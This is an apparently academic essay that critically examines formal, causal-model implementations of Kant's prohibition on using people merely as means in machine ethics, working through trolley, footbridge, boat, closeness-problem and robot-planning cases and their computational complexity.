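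Lindner and Bentzen say that the example shows how demanding the categorical imperative is. They accept that a passenger's goals for a taxi trip must include the driver's earnings, and that the goals of someone fighting off a would-be murderer must include keeping the attacker out of jail. Most passengers have no such goal, so under the test they do wrong even if they are courteous, pay and tip. Parfit's example of a gangster buying coffee, also in the encyclopedia, illustrates the difficulty. The gangster regards the barista as a mere tool, which is an ugly attitude, but he pays for his coffee and does not seem to act wrongly in buying it. The test forbids both his purchase and a polite customer's if all they want is coffee.

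The test handles self-defence worse. A push that frees someone from an attacker is bad for the attacker and causes the escape, so the attacker is a means and the test requires that they also be an end. Wanting to keep the attacker out of jail would meet the first condition for this. The second is that no goal may be bad for the attacker, so a victim who pushes partly so the police can make an arrest fails the test.

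Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, children included, because honesty is good for business. He says the merchant's conduct conforms to duty, although it is not done from duty. The causal test does not separate these two judgements. It forbids a fair sale to a child because, although the sale benefits the child and produces the profit, the child's benefit is not among the merchant's goals.

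Kleingeld uses the merchant to explain a harder case, in which a man roams the parks hoping to become famous by saving someone. He finds an unconscious jogger and resuscitates her purely for the glory. On Kleingeld's account, he uses her merely as a means, and his maxim is impermissible. Resuscitating her is still permissible, and may be his duty.

One could defend the verdict on the flowers as a criticism of Bob's reasons for giving them. The verdict would be reasonable if Bob could respond by coming to care about Alice. But Lindner and Bentzen also have robots in mind, and a robot whose only goal was publicity and that could not change that goal would have to leave the jogger on the ground.

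### Refusing to help

Alice is drowning after an accident. Bob, who has everything he needs, can either rescue her or refrain. Even Reading 2 does not forbid refraining, although Alice's death is bad for her and refraining has no goal that could make her an end. As in the trolley case, *refrain* appears in no equation, and interventions show that it causes nothing that affects her.

| Situation | accident | rescue | refrain | drown |
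|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob refrains | true | false | true | true |
| Intervention: *refrain* set to false | true | false | false | true |
| Intervention: *rescue* set to true | true | true | true | false |

No equation connects the two actions, so switching off *refrain* does not switch on *rescue*. In the second row, Bob neither rescues Alice nor refrains from rescuing her, which is impossible in reality, and she drowns as before. The third row shows that the lack of a rescue causes her death. But Bob's action in this model is *refrain*, and the test covers only what that action causes.

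Olson's logic instead represents failing to help as the negation of helping, and this negation can be a cause. Philosophers still dispute whether omissions cause anything, but Olson thinks it clear that failing to help a drowning child matters morally. If ¬*rescue* replaced *refrain* in Lindner and Bentzen's test, Reading 2 would forbid Bob to walk away. Reading 1 would still permit it, because Alice's drowning does not help him achieve anything.

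On this case Reading 1 is close to Kant, who does not accuse a man who refuses to help of using anyone. Kant says that humanity could survive if nobody helped anybody, but that such a man does nothing to further other people's ends. Kleingeld agrees that letting someone drown is wrong even though it does not use that person. She rejects one interpretation of Kant because it would count the drowning person as used simply for being affected by the refusal. Reading 2 is as broad as that interpretation, and it excuses Bob only because of how the model encodes doing nothing.

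The permission to rescue Alice is also fragile, because the model contains nothing good or bad for Bob. If we add the entry (*rescue*, Bob, −) for his ruined clothes, the rescue affects Bob and causes the goal, so he is a means, but no goal is good for him. Both readings then forbid the rescue, as they forbid giving blood. Bob could avoid this by also aiming at something good for himself, such as a reward.

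Kant's view is nearly the opposite. He imagines a man so weighed down by his own grief that other people's troubles no longer move him, but who still makes himself help them because it is his duty. Kant says the man's help has genuine moral worth only then. If helping leaves him worse off in any way and he wants nothing for himself, the test forbids him to help.

### Counting the people helped

Lindner and Bentzen add a rule called the meritorious principle to handle the duty to help. The agent should choose, from the actions that pass the test, one whose goals benefit the most moral patients. Rescuing Alice has a goal that benefits one person and refraining has no goals, so Bob should rescue her. If several actions tie, the agent may choose among them freely or at random.

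The rule cannot repair the case of the ruined clothes, because it ranks only actions that have already passed the test. It also depends on Bob having no reason to refrain. People who refuse to help usually have one, and in Olson's version of Kant's example the reason is leisure. If Bob refrains in order to enjoy his afternoon, refraining has a goal that benefits one patient, Bob. Saving Alice also benefits one patient, so the two actions tie and the rule lets him choose either.

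Checking for prohibitions first and counting people afterwards seems a reasonable way to build a Kantian program. Kant writes that whatever has a price has an equivalent, whereas dignity has none, and that no one can bring dignity "into computation or comparison" with price. This is a reason not to sacrifice one person for several others. The meritorious principle doesn't license that, since a surgeon who takes an unwilling person's organs fails the test before any counting begins. But pulling three people out of the water instead of one, when it is impossible to save them all, doesn't put a price on anyone.

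The problem is that the rule counts the people who benefit but ignores how much is at stake for each of them. Suppose Bob's third option is to buy coffee for two colleagues because he wants to please them both. The rule prefers this to saving Alice's life because its goals benefit two people. Lindner and Bentzen mention a second condition that one might find in Kant, to prevent as many people as possible from suffering through circumstances, and note that it agrees with the first in the original example. In the coffee example the two conditions conflict, and they do not say which takes priority.

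The rule is also stricter than a wide duty, which leaves people some choice. The rule allows a choice only when there is a tie, so anyone who spends an evening reading alone when a visit would cheer up two neighbours breaks it. Lindner and Bentzen base the rule on Kant's remark that everyone should try to further the ends of others as far as possible, which sounds like a call to do the most good.

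### Neglected talents

In the last example, Bob could become a great artist but wonders whether he may be lazy and enjoy life instead. Lindner and Bentzen say they cannot handle this case. Both choices benefit Bob, so he is an end either way and both pass the test. The meritorious principle does not rank either choice above the other, because each benefits one person. Adding an audience for Bob's paintings would break the tie, but Lindner and Bentzen reject this as cheating, since Kant presents the duty as one Bob owes to himself.

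Adding more detail about Bob doesn't help. If the modeller adds a variable for his developed talent and marks it as good for him, art benefits Bob in two ways, but the rule counts people, not benefits, so he still counts once. If the modeller instead marks his wasted talent as bad for him, the waste is a side effect of laziness. His enjoyment is a goal that is good for him, so he remains an end and the test still permits him to be lazy.

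Kant argues that human beings have predispositions to greater perfection, which belong to nature's ends for humanity. Neglecting them is compatible with preserving humanity but not with furthering it. Lindner and Bentzen reply that they do not know what furthering humanity would mean, beyond people feeling happy. Kant did mean more than happiness, since he argues earlier in the *Groundwork* that if happiness were nature's purpose for human beings, instinct would have served it better than reason. To represent his objection to laziness, a model would need to distinguish what develops a person's capacities from what merely gives pleasure, but the affect relation uses the same plus sign for both.

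## How the description of a case can change the verdict

Lindner and Bentzen define what an entry in the affect relation looks like, but not when a modeller should make one. The definition accepts any combination of event, person and sign. If someone pushes a man to his death, the modeller can record the push, the fall, the death or all three as bad for him. In their trolley model, Lindner and Bentzen attach the harm to the outcome (whether each person survives), but in the amputation case they attach it to the action. They don't explain this difference, which can decide the verdict. The Kantian verdicts below come from applying the published definitions and are not results from the 2018 paper.

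### The footbridge

The trolley switch case is usually paired with one in which a bystander on a footbridge can stop the trolley only by pushing a man onto the track. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reports that many people think the push is wrong and the switch is permissible. The obvious explanation under the humanity formula is that the pusher uses the man's body to stop the trolley. A test for mere use should get this case right if it gets any right.

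The actions are *push* and *refrain*, the only goal of pushing is *saved*, and the equations are:

```
onTrack := push
stopped := onTrack
dead    := onTrack
saved   := stopped
```

The five people on the track can count as one moral patient here. Their rescue is the goal and is good for them, so they are treated as ends. The verdict therefore depends on how the man is treated.

| Situation | push | onTrack | stopped | dead | saved |
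|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | true | true | true | true | true |
| Intervention: *dead* set to false | true | true | true | false | true |
| Intervention: *onTrack* set to false | true | false | false | false | false |

If the modeller follows the trolley model and lists only the man's death as affecting him, Reading 1 permits the push. The man is not a means, because his body would stop the trolley even if he lived, so his death does not help to save anyone. If the modeller adds the entry (*onTrack*, man, −), the man is a means, because the five die when an intervention takes him off the track. No goal is good for him, so Reading 1 now forbids the push, although the physical events and the bystander's purpose are the same in both models.

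Ignoring the signs, there are sixteen ways to mark the man as affected or unaffected by *push*, *onTrack*, *stopped* and *dead*. Reading 1 permits the push in two of them, when nothing affects him and when only his death does. Reading 2 permits it only when nothing affects him. Reading 2 is therefore much harder to manipulate, but it also forbids the trolley switch, so it cannot explain why people judge the two cases differently.

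A modeller can record that landing in front of a trolley is bad for someone only if the model has a variable for landing there. A shorter file might leave that variable out and contain only *saved* := *push* and *dead* := *push*. Apart from the names, this is the same as the small trolley file with one person on each track, so every principle in HERA would have to treat the push and the switch alike.

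Attaching the harm to the action itself would make intermediate steps unnecessary. With the entry (*push*, man, −), Reading 1 forbids the push, because an action counts as a cause of itself and the push also causes the rescue. But the same rule gives the entry (*pull*, *person6*, −) in the switch case, so Reading 1 forbids pulling the lever too. The two readings coincide for any action that brings about one of its goals, provided the modeller attaches every effect on a person to the action. Anyone who is a means on Reading 2 then has an entry under the action, and since the action causes both itself and the goal, that person is also a means on Reading 1.

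To get the usual pair of verdicts, the modeller has to be selective about what counts as affecting a person. Suppose the switch model also has a variable *diverted*, for the trolley's change of course. The diversion saves the five, so Reading 1 forbids the switch if the diversion affects the person on the side track. The modeller must therefore hold that landing in front of a trolley affects a person, but that having a trolley steered towards him does not affect him until it hits. The causal model contains no reason for this distinction, though there may be a good one.

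### The problem of closeness

Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the problem of closeness. It arises for the principle of double effect because an agent can often describe the means so narrowly that the harm no longer counts as part of them.

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) describes a party of cave explorers whose fat leader gets stuck in the exit while floodwater rises behind him. The explorers have a stick of dynamite, and Foot asks whether they could use it and say that they do not mean to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". She finds the suggestion ridiculous and thinks defenders of double effect would rightly reject it. But she expects them to have trouble saying how close a harm must be to what someone literally aims at to count as part of the aim.

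The explorers' model is the same as the footbridge model except for the names. The explosion clears the exit and also kills the man. If only his death is on the list, the explorers' excuse holds under Reading 1. The calculation sets his death to false while he is still blown to pieces, and the definitions don't rule out that combination.

The same trick works in many cases that don't involve caves. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a gunman agrees to break into a zoo and kill the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. He argues that he meant only to kill a mammal. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, explains that intentions seem so fine-grained that an agent hardly ever needs to intend a harm. Double effect would then forbid very little without a criterion of closeness, and a good one is hard to find.

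Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, proposes that a harm is too close to the intended means to count as merely foreseen when the means constitutes the harm instead of just causing it. In the cave case, the man's being blown up constitutes his being killed, with no later event needed to kill him. Turning a trolley, by contrast, causes a separate, later event.

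Fitzpatrick does not discuss the footbridge, but a modeller could turn the proposal into a rule that any event that constitutes a harm to someone must be listed as affecting them. Standing on a track does not constitute dying, so the model needs another variable, *hit*, which both stops the trolley and kills the man. If he dies at once, the impact plausibly constitutes his being killed. The rule then lists *hit* as affecting him, so Reading 1 forbids the push. It still permits the switch, because the impact on the side track plays no part in saving the five.

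The proposal is less clear when death comes later. Fitzpatrick imagines a woman who cuts an attacker so that she can escape while he is distracted, foreseeing that he will bleed to death the next day. The cut and the death are distinct events, so she can intend the cut without intending the death. The case of a man whose body stops a trolley and who dies in hospital the next day seems similar. But the Kantian verdict still holds, because the impact constitutes an injury and the affect relation, though too crude for other cases, treats injury and death alike.

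Fitzpatrick accepts that there will be grey areas, as there are between day and night, and offers no necessary and sufficient conditions for constitution. He also makes an exception for conventions. For example, a teacher can give a student a deserved F without intending the student to lose financial aid, even if the teacher knows that university rules make the student ineligible as a result. This seems reasonable for a person thinking a case through, but a modeller has to either include the entry or leave it out.

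Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to avoid the problem of closeness by asking whether the agent means to affect the victim, whatever the agent says about the harm. In what Quinn calls direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. Quinn thinks this is harder to justify than other harmful agency because it presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. This is close to the idea behind the humanity formula, and Quinn defends the view on loosely Kantian grounds.

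This suggests a different rule, that the list should include every event that involves a person, even if it is neither good nor bad for them. Reading 1 suits this rule because it ignores the sign. The pusher uses the man on the footbridge because he is involved in stopping the trolley, whereas the person on the side track is involved in nothing that helps the five. The rule also covers Alice when she smiles at Bob's flowers only out of politeness, though the modeller would still have to give her entry a plus or a minus because the format has no neutral sign.

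Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, attack Quinn's distinction with a series of cases about a bomb in a library. In one, you send Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry it away from some valuable books, and it kills her. In another, you carry the bomb away from the books yourself and leave it on the table where she is working. Only the first is direct agency, but they think both are equally hard to justify. This is evidence against Quinn's claim that direct agency is harder to justify, but weaker evidence against direct agency as an account of use, because you use Mary as a porter in the first case but not in the second, where you wrong her in some other way. If her death is her only entry in the second case, Reading 1 permits you to leave the bomb beside her.

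Fitzpatrick's own objection to Quinn concerns a bomber who plans to destroy an evacuated city so that the enemy government, watching from afar, will believe that many civilians have died. The population returns at the last minute, and he bombs the city anyway. The plan would work with nobody there, so Quinn's account does not treat the attack as direct agency. Fitzpatrick thinks the attack belongs with ordinary terror bombing, because destroying an inhabited city constitutes killing its inhabitants. On Reading 1, the verdict again depends on whether the modeller lists the city's destruction as affecting the civilians, or lists only their deaths.

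A harm can be too closely tied to what an agent intends to count as a side effect, even though the agent does not use the victim as a means. Fitzpatrick draws this distinction for a bomber who obliterates a whole area to kill one militant. The bomber cannot call the civilian deaths a side effect, but the civilians' presence is incidental to his plan and he does not use them as means. A rule that repairs the doctrine of double effect may therefore count too many people as used when it is applied to a test of who is treated as a means.

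The usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a falling child shows how this can happen. The shove clears the path and the clear path saves the child, just as the man's landing on the track stops the trolley and saves the five. If the shove affects the spectator, the spectator counts as a means under Reading 1, which forbids the rescue, although some philosophers deny that the usher uses anyone. Unlike the bystander, who needs the man, the usher does not need the spectator. A modeller could test for this difference by adding a background variable, *present*, and setting it to false. Reading 1 does not include this test, because it covers only the action and its effects.

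Some defenders of double effect reject any closeness rule. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, holds that people intend only their ends and what they think is necessary to reach them, not other effects, even inseparable ones. On this view, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to absorb the blast, not to die. Critics worry about how much this allows. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) gives the example of someone who fires a flame-thrower at an attacker at close range and who, on such a view, may intend only to incapacitate him.

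The soldier is also a problem for the causal test. If absorbing the blast affects him, he is a means to saving his comrades, and he isn't an end unless he also aims at something good for himself. The entry that rules out the push therefore rules out the sacrifice too. The model doesn't represent his choice, so its equations would be the same if somebody shoved him onto the grenade, a variation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan.

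In *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless build on Quinn's distinction and propose that, other things equal, direct agency needs a stronger justification when some harm is unavoidable in achieving a good. According to the encyclopedia, no clear solution to the closeness problem has emerged. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest version of the objection is a dilemma that nobody has yet solved.

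A modeller's own moral opinion can easily affect what goes on the list. The encyclopedia describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are readier to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. A modeller who already thinks the push is wrong may naturally list *onTrack* for it but never think to list *diverted* for the switch. The program's verdict would then repeat the modeller's opinion. Black (2019) has a related worry that intention seems less connected with a person's agency if outsiders can supply it by redescribing what the person did. One partial safeguard is to run the checker on every plausible version of the list and see whether the verdict changes.

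### A man who would have drowned anyway

The affect relation is not the only source of trouble. In a dilemma from the 2017 paper on HERA by Lindner and colleagues, an overloaded boat is about to sink. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, he will die but the other three will live. Otherwise all four will drown. With clearer names, the equations are:

```
sinks     := ¬throw
manDies   := throw ∨ sinks
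othersDie := sinks
```

The sign ∨ means "or". The man's death has the value −1 and the other three deaths together −3, while the corresponding survivals are worth +1 and +3. HERA's version of double effect permits an action if it meets five conditions:

1. The action in itself has a value of at least zero.
2. The agent intends nothing with a negative value.
3. The agent intends something with a positive value.
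4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The values of everything the action causes add up to more than zero.

HERA's version of double effect follows the traditional principle fairly closely, but it omits the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s requirement that agents achieve the good without the harm if they can. HERA checks each action separately, so it would still permit the crew to throw out the man under this principle even if they could lighten the boat by throwing out some cargo instead.

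In the boat case as described, all five conditions hold. Lindner and colleagues anticipate the objection that the crew use a death as a means, which condition 4 forbids. They answer that throwing the man overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, since he still goes down with the boat and dies under the intervention that stops the throw.

The calculation is correct, but the verdict does not depend on it. Condition 4 is met because his death does not save the others, who would be just as safe if he went overboard and survived. Condition 5 is met even if his death is counted, because the total is still +2. If he had a life jacket at his seat and would have survived the sinking, so that *manDies* := *throw*, HERA's double effect principle would still permit the crew to throw him out. It also permits the push from the footbridge if the modeller gives a negative value only to the death, because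 the death is again not what saves the others. If being on the track has a negative value too, condition 4 is not met and the push is forbidden.

The Kantian test, however, depends on what would have happened anyway. Both readings consider only events that the action causes, and the throw does not cause the man's death by the but-for standard. If his death is the only thing that affects him, he is not a means on either reading, and both permit the throw. This is surprising for Reading 2, which is supposed to cover everyone the action affects.

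If the modeller lists the throw itself as bad for the man, both readings forbid it. The modeller could instead add a consequence, *overboard* := *throw*, and list that as bad for him. The verdict then depends on how the rest of the model uses the new variable.

| What affects the man | Equation for *sinks* | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *manDies* | ¬*throw* | permits | permits |
| *overboard* | ¬*throw* | permits | forbids |
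| *overboard* | ¬*overboard* | forbids | forbids |
| *throw* | ¬*throw* | forbids | forbids |

The two equations for *sinks* give the same result whether or not the crew throw him, and differ only under an intervention in which they throw him but he does not end up overboard. The physical facts can settle which equation is right. If he caught hold of the rail, the boat would still be too heavy, so *sinks* should depend on *overboard*, and an engineer could correct the equation without taking a view on ethics.

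The verdict also depends on the model's lack of time. The variable *manDies* covers both drowning now and drowning in ten minutes. If the modeller splits it into *diesNow* := *throw* and *diesLater* := *sinks*, and lists both as bad for the man, the throw does cause the earlier death, so Reading 2 forbids the throw.

The Kantian test permits the throw in the original case because the but-for definition fails to connect it with the man's death. One might defend the permission on two other grounds, though the test relies on neither. The first is that the man loses almost nothing and three people live. Foot's cave story has a similar version, in which the man's head is inside the cave and he will drown with the rest. HERA's Pareto principle, which rejects an option if another is better in some respect and worse in none, permits only the throw. One may also doubt whether the crew use the man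 at all, since the boat would not have been overloaded without him.

### Two victims where one would do

As the case of the robber and the two cashiers showed, but-for causation also fails when an agent uses more people than necessary. Suppose the bystander on the footbridge pushes two men at once, and either would be heavy enough to stop the trolley:

```
onTrack1 := push
onTrack2 := push
stopped  := onTrack1 ∨ onTrack2
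saved    := stopped
```

This time the modeller lists being on the track as bad for each man, which was enough to forbid pushing one man alone. But if an intervention takes either man off the track, the other still stops the trolley, so neither man's presence there is a but-for cause of the rescue. Under Reading 1, the bystander therefore uses nobody and may push both men, even though pushing one is forbidden and the second victim is not needed to stop the trolley.

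Reading 2 avoids this problem because it does not require the effect on a person to contribute to a goal. Reading 1 also avoids it if the modeller attaches the harm to the push, but then it again forbids pulling the trolley switch.

Halpern and Pearl developed a fuller definition of actual cause for cases of this kind. It exists in several versions. In the one that Halpern prefers in *Actual Causality* (2016), the book that Lindner and Bentzen cite, a set of events X is an actual cause of an outcome if:

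1. The events in X and the outcome all happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if one holds them at their actual values and changes the events in X, the outcome does not happen.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

A but-for cause is the simplest case, where X contains one event and nothing is held fixed. Holding something fixed can block a backup cause that never took effect. On the boat, the backup is the sinking. Because the boat does not in fact sink, we can hold *sinks* at false and then set *throw* to false. The man is now neither in the water nor on a sinking boat, so he lives. The throw is therefore an actual cause of his death, and a version of Reading 2 that used this definition would forbid it. Lindner and colleagues mention Halpern's definitions in a footnote and set them aside as irrelevant to their purposes, but adopting them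 would overturn their explanation of this case.

The case of the man who is shot while dying of poison needs a more detailed model, because *dead* := *shot* ∨ *poisoned* leaves nothing useful to hold fixed. The modeller has to represent how each death would come about:

```
shotKills   := shot
poisonKills := poisoned ∧ ¬shotKills
dead        := shotKills ∨ poisonKills
```

The shot kills him before the poison can, so *poisonKills* is false in the actual case. Removing the shot while holding *poisonKills* false lets him live, so the shot is a cause of his death. The poison is not a cause, because the shot still kills him if the poison is removed, whatever is held fixed. Philosophers call this preemption, where one potential cause takes effect before another can.

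With the two men on the track, the outcome is overdetermined, since both are in place when the trolley arrives and neither cause preempts the other. Changing *onTrack1* alone does not stop the rescue, whichever other variables are held at their actual values. Changing both variables does, and neither is enough by itself, so the pair is an actual cause and each man's being on the track is part of it. Lindner and Bentzen's definition does not allow for joint causes. Repairing Reading 1 would require replacing its but-for relation and also counting a person as a means when what affects them is part of a cause of a goal. The bystander then uses both men, and the robber uses both cashiers. The condition that no smaller part of a cause is enough by itself is essential, because without it one could add any irrelevant event to the pair and call that event part of the cause.

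Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version reaches this result more directly. Under certain restrictions, it allows setting other variables to values they did not actually have. With the second man off the track, the rescue depends entirely on the first, so each man's presence is a cause in its own right.

Both versions take more computing than a but-for test, which needs one intervention for each pair of events. The number of sets of variables one might hold fixed doubles with each added variable, reaching about a million with twenty variables. The computation is still manageable for examples of this size.

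The fuller definition does not help with the first footbridge model, in which only the man's death affects him. Nothing depends on *dead*, so changing it cannot affect the rescue, whatever one holds fixed. Reading 1 still permits the push. It also permits the throw from the boat if the man's death is the only thing listed as affecting him, because that death, though now a consequence of the throw, does not save the others. With a better account of causation, the modeller can work out what the man's fall onto the track causes, but still has to decide whether the fall affects him.

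## Judging plans with several steps and uncertain outcomes

Lindner and Bentzen's test evaluates one action at a time, and its models include no uncertainty. But robots mostly carry out plans, in which early steps make later ones possible, and the outcomes are rarely certain. Judging a plan step by step can go wrong even when its outcome is certain. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) point out in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* that a utilitarian who judged each step separately could never accept a temporary loss for a larger gain later.

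Lindner and colleagues model the world as a list of facts. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which change some of the facts. Other events, such as the trolley's progress along the track, happen by themselves at set times. The goal is a condition on the final state. The modeller gives every fact and every action of the agent a number for how good or bad it is. Lindner and colleagues use this model to define six principles and prove how hard it is, in the worst case, to check a finished plan against each.

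| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions is bad in itself | polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism | no reachable state is better than its final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | skipping some of its actions would not remove any harm from the final state | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | no other plan would avoid any harm in the final state | PSPACE-complete |
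| Do no instrumental harm | no harm in the final state is a means to a goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it satisfies deontology and do no instrumental harm, has a good goal and no bad one, and does more good than harm overall | co-NP-complete |

None of the six is Kantian. The models have no list of persons, so they cannot represent whether a goal is good for the person the plan uses. A journal version followed in 2020. Its abstract, as given by Lindner in *Felix Lindner Publications*, describes the same two tasks, judging whole plans and working out how much computation this takes.

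### A harm in step one that enables step three

In these models, a fact is a means to a goal if the plan achieves the goal but would fail if some of its actions no longer produced the fact. The program tests this by deleting the fact from those actions' effects and running the plan again, skipping any later action whose precondition no longer holds.

Suppose a hospital robot has to fetch a drug from a storeroom, and the caretaker would stop it. The robot plans to lock him in the boiler room, drive to the storeroom and take the drug. Being trapped has a value of −1, and getting the drug has a value of +3.

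| Step | As planned | With *trapped* deleted from the effects of *lock* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. *lock* | the caretaker is trapped | the caretaker is free |
| 2. *drive* | the robot is at the storeroom | the robot is at the storeroom |
| 3. *take*, which requires the caretaker to be trapped | the robot has the drug | the program skips this step |

The caretaker's confinement is therefore a means to getting the drug, and the plan violates both the ban on instrumental harm and the principle of double effect. Checking each step separately against the same goal would miss this, because locking the door does harm but does not yet achieve the goal, while taking the drug achieves the goal but adds no harm.

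If the plan has a fourth step in which the robot lets the caretaker out, the ban on instrumental harm permits it, however long he was locked in, because the ban covers only harms that still exist in the final state. Lindner and colleagues know that their do-no-harm principle allows an agent to cause harm and then heal it. They say a modeller who dislikes this can add a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true forever. This works for the do-no-harm principle, because skipping *lock* would remove the permanent fact, here *wasTrapped*. It does not work for the ban on instrumental harm, because the robot still gets the drug if one deletes *wasTrapped* and leaves *trapped* alone, so *wasTrapped* is not a means to anything. It would be better to check every harmful fact that holds at any point in the plan.

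*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) states an agent's values in linear temporal logic, which can describe a whole sequence of states. A modeller could use this logic to require that the caretaker is never trapped, so the robot would still break the rule if it trapped him and then released him. But the rule would also forbid trapping him as a side effect, because it concerns what happens, not what would have happened otherwise.

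The problem of closeness also arises for plans. In the footbridge model that Lindner and colleagues use, the man is either on the bridge or "dead on track", so a single fact covers both his position and his death. Deleting that fact removes both his death and the obstacle that stops the trolley, so his death counts as a means. If the modeller instead uses separate variables for his position and his death, the verdict on instrumental harm depends, as in HERA, on whether being on the track has a negative value. Double effect would forbid the push either way, because the modeller has marked pushing as bad in itself.

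### Which effects to delete

The definition refers to "some of the plan's actions" because the same fact can come from several of them. In one of the paper's examples, a plan includes turning on an electric light and lighting a candle to make an object visible. Deleting the illumination from only one action changes nothing, since the other still lights the room, so one has to delete it from both. But deleting an effect from every action does not always work. If a plan includes pressing a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the light in the same final state, while deleting one changes it. Lindner and colleagues therefore try every combination. They criticise the account of means in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) for not allowing combinations of actions to be causes.

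Their own solution covers cases where a plan produces the same fact several times. It does not cover the two men pushed off the footbridge together, because their positions on the track are different facts. It can also classify an action as a means when it does not seem to be one. Suppose the light is off, the goal is for it to be off, and the plan presses the switch twice. Deleting one press would leave the light on, so pressing the switch counts as a means to the goal, even though the agent would have achieved it by doing nothing.

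A Kantian version for plans could keep this definition but replace harmful facts with facts that affect a person, as in Reading 1. The test would then be whether the goal is good for that person. Sending the caretaker to a free lunch to get rid of him would fail this test, as the gift of flowers does, unless the drug is for him. In that case he is an end, and the test would even allow the robot to lock him in.

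### What the complexity results mean

Given a harm and the right set of actions, anyone can confirm that a plan uses the harm as a means by running the plan again. Finding that set is harder, because if thirty actions all produce the same harm, there are more than a billion sets to try. Co-NP-completeness means that no method is fast on every plan unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This matters less in practice, because only actions that produce the harm need to be considered. The caretaker's case has one such action, so there is one deletion to try.

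Checking a plan against utilitarianism or the Asimovian principle requires comparing it with everything else the agent could have done, which is as hard as planning itself. Checking for instrumental harm is easier, as far as anyone knows. Finding a plan that passes is a separate task. In *Moral Planning*, a student project at Freiburg, Benninger (2018) tried several ways of generating plans that satisfy the "do no harm" principle.

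*Accounting for Context* (2026) treats the amount of computation a moral theory requires as a reason to give it less credence, meaning less weight in a decision made under moral uncertainty. It assumes that nobody can implement consequentialist theories efficiently, partly because predicting the effects of actions takes a lot of computation. That is a good reason to use a shortcut, but it is hard to see why it should make a theory less likely to be true. A ban on using people as means also depends on causal predictions, so it would lose some credence too.

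### Causes that only raise a probability

Suppose the caretaker guards the storeroom on only one night in ten, and the robot does not know which. Locking him in raises its chance of getting the drug from 90% to 100%. One could say that trapping him is a means whenever intervening to trap him makes success more likely than intervening to leave him free. The robot then uses him every night. One could instead apply the but-for test to each night separately. The robot then uses him only on the one night in ten when he is on guard, and locking him in on the other nine has no effect on whether it gets the drug. The first answer seems closer to what people mean by using someone, since the robot has the same plan and the same reason every night.

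But checking only whether an act raises the probability of success can miss cases of using someone as a means. Suppose that on half the nights the caretaker is on guard and locking him in is the only way past him. On the other half he is asleep, and locking him in sets off an alarm that seals the storeroom. The robot succeeds half the time whether or not it locks him in, so trapping him does not raise its chances. Yet whenever it locks him in and gets the drug, it succeeds only because he is trapped. The success rates would be the same in a hospital where the drug is in stock half the time and the caretaker never interferes, so telling the two hospitals apart also requires a model of how the robot succeeds.

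*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines expected harm in a way that could be adapted to this problem. It takes the cases in which a baseline decision turned out harmless and considers the expected outcome in those same cases under a different decision. A similar measure of use would take the cases in which the plan succeeds and calculate how often it would have failed if the person had not been affected. The result is 10% for the caretaker who is on guard one night in ten, 100% for the one with the alarm, and zero in the hospital where he never interferes.

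### Whether a small chance of using someone counts

Someone still has to decide how high a probability is too high. Every car journey carries a small risk of hitting a pedestrian. Under Reading 1, the test still allows driving, because hitting a pedestrian would not help the driver arrive. Under Reading 2, a pedestrian who is hit is a means, so the test forbids driving if even a small chance counts.

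Reading 1 has its own difficult cases. Suppose the robot locks the boiler room without looking inside, with a 1% chance of trapping someone who would otherwise have stopped it. If any chance counts, the robot may not lock the door. A 5% threshold would allow this, but over a hundred nights the chance of trapping at least one person is about 63%. The threshold would therefore permit locking the door on each night considered separately, but forbid a single plan to do so for a hundred nights.

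*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses weights instead of a threshold. It is a benchmark of 98 trolley-style problems for agents that learn by trial and error. An agent's score on a prohibition falls as the probability of breaking it rises, and higher-ranked norms have much larger weights. In the paper's worked example, not harming anyone by a personal action such as a push has a weight of 200, and minimising deaths has a weight of 1.

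These weights imply an exchange rate between avoiding personal harm and saving lives. Suppose an agent can save five people by running across a crowded footbridge to a brake, but has a probability *p* of knocking one bystander to their death. Before dividing by the total weight of 201, standing still scores 200, because the agent harms nobody personally but all five die. Running scores 200(1 − *p*) + (1 − 0.2*p*), which is higher when *p* is below about 0.5%. Many people would accept that risk, but under a strict ban the number of lives saved would not affect the answer.

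The norm also treats accidentally knocking someone over the same as pushing them into the trolley's path, so it does not test whether someone is being used as a means. Rosen and colleagues suggest counterfactual norms as future work. On the standard footbridge problem, an agent trained only to complete its task scored 0.520, hardly better than a random agent's 0.508. An agent whose training reward also penalised norm violations scored 0.889.

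### Planning when moral theories disagree

The agent may also be uncertain which moral theory is right. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) formalises a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson for such cases. The agent imagines looking back from each possible outcome of each option and asks whether the choice would still seem justified given what it knew at the time. Suppose a company can either make a cosmetic or research a drug with an even chance of saving lives. If it makes the cosmetic, its directors may later regret passing up that chance, but they have no such regret if the research fails, because they accepted the risk when they decided.

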